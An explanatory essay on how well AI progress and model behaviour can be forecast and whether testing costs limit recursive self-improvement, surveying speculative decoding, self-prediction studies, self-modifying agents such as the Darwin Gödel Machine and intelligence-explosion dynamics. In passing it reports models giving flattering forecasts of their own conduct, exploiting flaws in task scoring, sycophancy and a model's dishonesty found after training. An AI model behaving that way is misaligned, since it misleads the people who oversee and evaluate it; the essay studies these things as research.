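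Forecasts of AI progress by a given date have been too slow, too fast and sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete half the time already looked too low by early March.

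A developer forecasting its own next model has an easier job, because it sets the budget and chooses the methods itself. Its main uncertainty is whether the curve from the small runs will hold. But that curve describes one method of building models, so when the developer invents a better method, it has to train new small models to find out how that method scales.

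## Can a model foretell single answers before they are worked out?

A scaling law might forecast that a successor will solve 700 of 1,000 problems, but it can't predict whether problem 417 will be one of them. That requires a forecaster that takes the problem itself as input. Another language model is an obvious candidate, and AI companies already use small models to predict what larger ones will write next.

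### How a small model drafts for a large one

For each token, a language model normally makes one pass through its parameters to compute probabilities, then picks the token at random according to them. Much of the time goes into moving parameters from memory to the processor, so a pass that checks several tokens can take about as long as a pass that produces one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) use the processor's spare capacity in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. A small model drafts the next k tokens, and the large model then computes its own probabilities for all those positions in a single pass.

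Suppose the small model gave a drafted token x the probability q(x), and the large model gives it p(x). The large model goes through the draft in order:

1. If p(x) is at least q(x), it keeps the token.
2. If p(x) is smaller, it keeps the token with probability p(x)/q(x).
3. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probabilities proportional to p − q.

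If the whole draft survives, the large model adds one more token of its own.

Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no". The large model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and the small model gives it 80%. The small model drafts "yes" 80% of the time, and the large model keeps three quarters of these drafts, which is 60% of all cases. The small model drafts "no" in another 20%, and the large model always keeps it. In the remaining 20%, the large model rejects "yes" and replaces it with "no". So "yes" comes up 60% of the time and "no" 40%, exactly as if the large model had run alone. This works for any two models, however bad the small one is.

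The large model keeps 80% of the drafts in this example. If it keeps each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a)

The 1 is the token that the large model supplies in every pass, a is the chance that it accepts the first drafted token, a² is the chance that it accepts the first two, and so on. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average.

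Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed the same method (*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, 2023). It made Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 2 to 2.5 times faster.

### Most tokens are easy to guess

In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model draft five tokens at a time for a related 7-billion-parameter model reasoning through mathematics problems. The average acceptance probability was about 0.92, for which the formula predicts 4.94 tokens per pass, and Meng measured 4.97. Acceptance didn't fall as the reasoning got longer, at least over the first 12,000 tokens.

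Results vary with the task. In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a drafting system that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses for its V4 models. In tests on a smaller model, with a maximum of eight tokens per pass, the system averaged 5.57 tokens per pass for mathematics, 5.12 for code and 3.49 for chat. In *Beneath the Tokens*, Sah (2026) measured between 2.37 and 2.60 tokens per pass, out of a possible three, for one of Google's small Gemma 4 models with its own drafter. Leviathan and colleagues found that a translation model with 11 billion parameters accepted about 20% of guesses even from a lookup table that used only the previous token.

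These rates overstate how well the small models forecast. A drafter predicts only a few tokens at a time, starting from text that the large model has already corrected. If the large model has a 92% chance of accepting each token, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts 1,000 in a row is less than one in 10^35. Without the corrections, the small model would write its own solution, and by the argument from skill it couldn't match all of a better model's answers.

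Some drafters also get help from the run they are forecasting. DeepSeek's takes the large model's internal activations as an input, and so do all six designs that Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026) compare in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*

### Checking takes as much computation as writing

The large model must still process every token in the final text, along with the drafted tokens it rejects. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, it processes five positions to get 3.36 tokens. That is about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as when it writes alone, even ignoring the small model's work. If the successor in the running example used speculative decoding, its test would take about 1.5 × 10^12 steps instead of 10^12. The answers would arrive sooner because the hardware would do more of the steps at once, so speculative decoding speeds up the run but doesn't provide a forecast that takes less computation.

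To save computation, a forecaster would have to leave some tokens unchecked, which requires knowing which guesses to trust. DeepSeek's drafter estimates the chance that each guess will survive the large model's check. When Cheng and colleagues discarded the guesses with low estimates before the check, the share of chat tokens that survived rose from 45.7% to 95.7%. These shares count the token that the large model supplies itself, which inflates the higher figure. DeepSeek uses the estimates to decide which guesses to check, and the large model still checks every guess that remains.

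Meng's results give some reason to think that the wrong guesses matter, so skipping checks could do harm. The large model accepted at least 93% of the small model's numbers and mathematical operators. It accepted 79% of words such as "wait", "however" and "check", and 44% when the small model came from a different family of models. These words often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach, so a wrong guess there could lead to a different answer. Meng gave the small model extra training aimed at such words, but this didn't increase the number of tokens per pass.

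However, Zhou and colleagues found that the large model tends to reject the small model's tokens where it is itself uncertain about the next one. If it ran again, it might choose a different token at that point and still reach the same answer. Acceptance rates alone therefore don't show how much the rejected tokens matter. To test this directly, researchers could keep the small model's token, let the large model continue from there, and measure how often the final answer changes.

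### Forecasting one's own next answer

A model might be better placed than any other to forecast its own answers. It avoids an endless regress of simulating itself if it gives a short forecast without first working out the full answer. A successful forecast of this kind could replace hundreds of forward passes with a few.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own responses to a prompt, and trained other models to predict the same properties. Every model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. The researchers tested pairs of models in both directions, so the result can't be due to one model being the better predictor.

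Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten models without any such training. In one task, a model had to name a particular word of its answer, such as the third, before writing the answer. The models were exactly right between 38% and 60% of the time. This is less impressive if the word comes early, because writing the first three words takes only slightly longer than naming the third. The paper's main text gives positions from the first word to the tenth, but its appendix lists only the first three.

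Another task is closer to what a system must do to forecast its successor. Naphade and colleagues collected 196 two-option ethical dilemmas on which three AI judges disagreed. They had each model reason through a dilemma step by step ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave each option. The model then had to forecast these averages without reasoning. The forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were. So the model could partly anticipate the result of a long calculation with a much shorter one.

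But that comparison can't show whether GPT-5.2 was using knowledge of itself or a general idea of what answer careful reasoning would reach. Naphade and colleagues therefore also had models forecast each other. On average, models were better at forecasting themselves (p = 0.021).

### Forecasting one's own habits

A developer often wants to know how a model will behave across many situations, such as how often it will lie under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can forecast this, using nine behavioural evaluations and models from six companies. Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, across different exam subjects. They then compared the measured rates with several kinds of forecast.

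| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, given its past results | +0.19 |
| Another model's forecast, given the same past results | +0.28 |
| The model's forecast about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model's forecast about AI agents in general, given the same questions | +0.28 |
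| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The models' descriptions of themselves were almost useless for forecasting their behaviour. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to an objection on any subject. Seeing the test questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about the model itself (the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance). The most capable models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at forecasting their own behaviour.

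The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering forecast. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts made from a description of the situation were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general.

These results are compatible with Binder and colleagues', since Blandfort and Pawar reproduced the gains from that kind of training. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its own responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, on kinds of property that weren't in its training. Its forecasts of its general behaviour hardly improved, with the correlation rising from +0.18 to +0.19. So a model can learn to forecast its response to a given prompt without learning how it tends to behave.

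Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation they haven't tested: when a model is about to respond, its activations may already contain information about the response, so training only has to teach the model to report it. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in the activations of any single pass. Other experiments show that models have limited access to their own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the activations of Anthropic's models. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

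Another drawback of training a model on its past behaviour is that the training changes the behaviour it is learning to forecast. Blandfort and Pawar found that a retrained model may partly describe what it was like before the training.

### Forecasting a stronger model

Very little research seems to test whether a weaker model can forecast which particular problems a stronger one will solve. The closest studies forecast how capable a model is overall, or how it tends to behave.

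The best forecast in Blandfort and Pawar's table came from averaging how other models had behaved, without asking any model for a prediction. The average was very good at predicting which exam subjects a model would find hard (a correlation of +0.83) and when it would exploit flaws in how a task was scored (+0.89), but much worse on two measures of whether AI agents follow a company's policies (−0.09 and +0.38). A predecessor's test results might therefore be a good guide to which subjects its successor will find difficult, but a poor guide to when it will break rules. However, the averages included models of all sizes, so they don't show how well weak models alone would predict a strong one.

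*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses judges calibrated on older models to estimate the abilities of newer ones. The judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models released in early 2025. They also work from transcripts, so a new model has to run before they can estimate its abilities.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to estimate, before a model is trained further, the probability that the training will make it more deceptive, say, or more sycophantic. An AI system reads the training examples and rates how strongly and how broadly they encourage bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the same problem arose in other models and how often the model misbehaved before the training.

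Researchers fitted the formula to 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new training data. About 80% of the time, the forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it didn't. Leading models that forecast directly, without the formula, did so 48% to 65% of the time, and models forecasting how training would affect them did worse than chance.

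This is a forecast because it comes before the training run it is about, but it is a rough one. The problem appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for Chen and colleagues' method. The result also doesn't show that a weak model can do the forecasting. The formula was fitted to results from weaker models, but GPT-5 read the training data, and it is more capable than GPT-4.1, one of the five "stronger" models in the test.

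## Does the cost of forecasting limit how fast AI can improve itself?

Current forecasts of a successor leave out a lot and are sometimes badly wrong, so a self-improving system will have to run many of the designs it considers. That suggests a sceptical argument about how fast AI can improve itself:

1. To improve itself, a system must find out what each candidate successor does.
2. Finding out takes about as much computation as running the candidate.
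3. Runs take time and money, and they take more of both as the candidates become more capable.
4. Therefore self-improvement can't accelerate much.

The argument is a reconstruction, and the writers who come closest to its premises don't draw its conclusion. Lloyd's remark that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort on average as making it is a version of premise 2, though his theorem doesn't support it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write that in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial, so their self-improving system tests each change. They also find full tests expensive, but they don't claim that testing must get more expensive with each generation, and they hope self-improvement will speed itself up.

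### Choosing takes less than knowing

A system choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better. Suppose one design solves 40% of the problems on a 1,000-problem test and the other solves 70%. If each is run on 30 of those problems, picked at random, the better design will score higher about 99% of the time, so 3% of the test is enough to choose between them.

Small differences between designs take much more testing to detect. To tell a design that solves 71% of problems from one that solves 70%, and be right 98% of the time, the system would have to run each on about 17,000 problems, or fewer if the two designs tended to fail on the same problems. A system that improves in many small steps may therefore need more testing than one that finds a few large improvements.

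A system with many candidate designs can test them in stages. Suppose it runs 1,000 designs on 10 problems each, the best 100 on 100 problems each, and the best 10 of those on 1,000 problems each. That takes 30,000 runs, while testing every design on 1,000 problems would take a million. But a design that solves 70% of problems has about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer of its first ten right, so the system will sometimes discard the best candidate early.

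Being sure that a successor is right on every input is a much stronger requirement, but it doesn't always take many runs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a system learns a rule about the last three binary digits of a number. The rule picks out some of these digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are eight such rules, and the correct answers for 1, 2 and 4 identify the right one, so three tests guarantee correct answers for every number. The choice of tests matters, because the answers for 3, 5 and 6 always leave two rules possible.

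The guarantee depends on knowing that the rule is of this kind. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract that knowledge from arbitrary programs, but adds that this does not limit how fast a system can improve itself.

### What a test costs beside training and use

Testing a language model takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train and run it. Running the largest Delphi model on a test of 1,000 problems takes about one four-millionth of the computation used to train it. If users later have it write 500 billion tokens, the test's 500,000 tokens are a millionth of that. So even if no forecast ever took less computation than running the model, testing the finished model would add little to the total computation, and one test can inform every later use.

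The sceptic can reply that a model has to be trained before anyone can test it, so the main burden of finding out what it can do is the training run. This is a better argument, but the developer has to train the design it chooses however good its forecasts are. Forecasts can only spare it from training the designs it rejects.

Suppose a developer compares ten designs using small trial runs that each take 3% of the computation of a full training run, then trains the winner. The total is 1.3 full training runs, compared with 10 if it had trained every design. A perfect forecaster that used no computation would cut the total by another 23%, to 1. In this example, scaling laws already provide most of the savings that a perfect forecaster could, as long as the small runs pick the right design.

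Time and computation are also separate constraints. A thousand computers could split the 1,000 problems in the running example and finish the test in a second, but extra computers can't shorten a single long trial if each part depends on the one before.

### Outputs that are easier to check than to forecast

A system can sometimes check its successor's work afterwards instead of forecasting it. For example, a successor might search for weeks for a proof in a formal language. A computer can then check the proof line by line, in a time that depends on the proof's length and not on how long the search took. The search still takes computing time, but the same run both tests the successor and produces the proof.

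Software is harder to check because most programs have no complete test for correct output. Sorting is an exception, since it is enough to confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. For most other programs, programmers write tests for selected cases. These tests take little computation, but a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested case.

Checking helps least with conduct over long periods. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a successor will stay honest while it manages a company's accounts for six months. The developer would need to observe about 3,000 such assignments without serious misconduct to be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000. The assignments could all run at once, but they would still take six months unless a simulation could replace the real company. A faster successor might not shorten this, since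 it would have to wait for customers and staff to reply.

The sceptical argument is strongest here. Models' forecasts of their own habits were almost useless in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, and OpenAI found out about GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty only after training the model.

### Whether slow runs mean slow growth

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose that a generation takes as long as its testing, that each generation needs h times as much testing as the one before, and that it works g times as fast. The time per generation then changes by a factor of h/g each time. If the first generation takes a time T, all the generations together take

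T × (1 + h/g + (h/g)² + (h/g)³ + …)

which adds up to T/(1 − h/g) if h is smaller than g, and grows without limit otherwise. The table shows three cases in which the first generation takes a year.

| h | g | Second generation | Tenth generation | First ten together | All generations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 9 months | 27 days | 3.8 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | No limit |
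| 3 | 2 | 18 months | 38 years | 113 years | No limit |

When h is 1.5, the system runs every candidate, no forecast takes less computation than a run, and testing grows by half with each generation. Each generation still takes a quarter less time than the last, because speed grows faster than testing.

When h is 3, the sceptic is right that each generation takes longer than the last, but progress doesn't stop. The system still doubles in speed with each generation, so its speed grows roughly as elapsed time to the power of 1.7, which is faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

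A forecaster that cut testing by a factor of ten in every generation would cut every time in the table by the same factor. When h is 3, the first ten generations would take 11 years instead of 113, but each would still take longer than the last. To reverse that trend, the factor would have to grow from one generation to the next. If it doubled every generation, h would fall from 3 to 1.5.

So a forecast that takes as much computation as a run sets the pace of self-improvement, and the ratio of h to g determines whether that pace slows. The hierarchy theorems don't determine h or g.

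### Ord on generation times

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that models of self-improvement have neglected the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. A common model treats improvement as continuous, with capability A growing at the rate kA^r. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Researchers use such curves to describe an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, though few if any expect capability to literally become infinite.

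Real systems improve in steps. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, even if every step is much larger than the last. Ord shows that capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition, and if their improvements add up without limit.

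He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and all the doublings together take four years. In the pacing model, h is 1 and g is 2.

The total time can grow without limit even if each generation is shorter than the last. For example, this happens if generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, although the first 1,000 take only about 7.5 years. In the pacing model, it happens if h/g stays below 1 but approaches it fast enough. Measurements of a few generations therefore can't show whether the total time has a limit.

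Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Suppose the first generation takes a year, including one month of work that faster AI can't speed up, and the other 11 months shrink by a quarter with each generation. The eleventh generation then takes about 1.6 months, and none takes less than one, so there can't be infinitely many generations in a finite time. But if each generation doubles the system's speed, the speed eventually doubles almost every month, which is growth of about 4,000-fold a year.

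This analysis supports the sceptic's claim that the time per cycle can prevent the most extreme kind of growth, but not the conclusion that self-improvement can't accelerate much. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress each year, which he considers dangerous. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### Systems that run their variants

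According to Ord, feedback loops in AI range from decades, for developing a new way to make chips, to seconds, for rewriting the code around a fixed model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of this fast kind. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, while Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with trial runs. They give the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, so they see no way to know whether it will help without trying it.

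The system starts with one agent, which consists of a fixed language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent tries to solve programming problems, starting with only 10 because the full test is expensive. Agents that do well get more.
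4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, so testing made up a much larger share of the cost than it would for a developer that trains new models.

Other systems also run their candidates before choosing among them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE, which scores a candidate only after running it, and AIDE², which modifies itself and keeps a change only after a test whose contents it cannot see.

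However, a self-improving system depends on how good an agent's successors are, and they may be much better or worse than the agent's own test score suggests. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes this reliance as a weakness and lets agents edit the procedure for proposing improvements, which people had written by hand in the earlier system.

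Measuring an agent's promise directly would mean running all its descendants, which would take far more computation than running the agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates it from the descendants that already exist. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine pools the results of an agent and all its descendants and keeps a probability distribution for the group's success rate. It then draws a random value from each distribution and next develops the agent whose group has the highest value. A group that has solved 3 problems out of 4 has a wide distribution, so it is often chosen again. A group that has solved 30 out of 50 has a narrower distribution, so it needs a high success rate to keep being chosen.

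These estimates had a correlation of 0.778 with the promise Wang and colleagues measured, and the system was 2.38 to 6.86 times faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It still learns only from runs, but it makes better use of their results. The speedup is valuable but much smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the running example.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Much of AI research consists of running experiments, and a researcher who chooses them well needs fewer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model or person under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip.

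Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared models with the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation, typically needing about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, and that rate shows no sign of accelerating.

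In the pacing model, greater efficiency of this kind means less testing per generation, and if it keeps growing, it reduces h. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the speed of AI progress. This raised, from 51% to 88%, the probability that better research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill on small tasks, where scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes, improves as quickly as skill in research at leading AI companies.

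Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can forecast an experiment's score without running the experiment. Each model read a description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same attempt, then predicted the score. The test covered 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the errors relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next.

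Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on this scale. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because scores vary when the same experiment is rerun with different random choices. The best models had an error of roughly 0.4, about halfway between the two. A forecast this rough could let a system skip an experiment that looks hopeless, but would often fail to show which of two promising ones is better. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap in late 2030.

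More thinking may also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) found weaker evidence of good judgement when models chose among their own ideas. Six leading models read recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, forecast whether each would succeed, and ranked them. Another system then attempted them all. The forecasts beat a guess based on the overall success rate. The models' first choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiments that AI judges valued most, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the first experiment each model had written down.

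### When running the experiment doesn't settle it

TasteVal gives the researcher a score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half or slightly more. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

Some research has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which often concerns the risks of systems that don't exist yet. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

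The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may not have been better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

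The comparison between people and models is less one-sided than it looks. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models couldn't. Before these discussions, the researchers' agreement with each other was only about 53%, so they too were close to chance. Baig and colleagues accept this description, but think that letting models reason for longer is a fairer way to give them more opportunity to reconsider.

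A system choosing between such proposals has a different problem from the one in the sceptical argument. Even if it had the resources to carry out both, it might still not know which had done more for safety.
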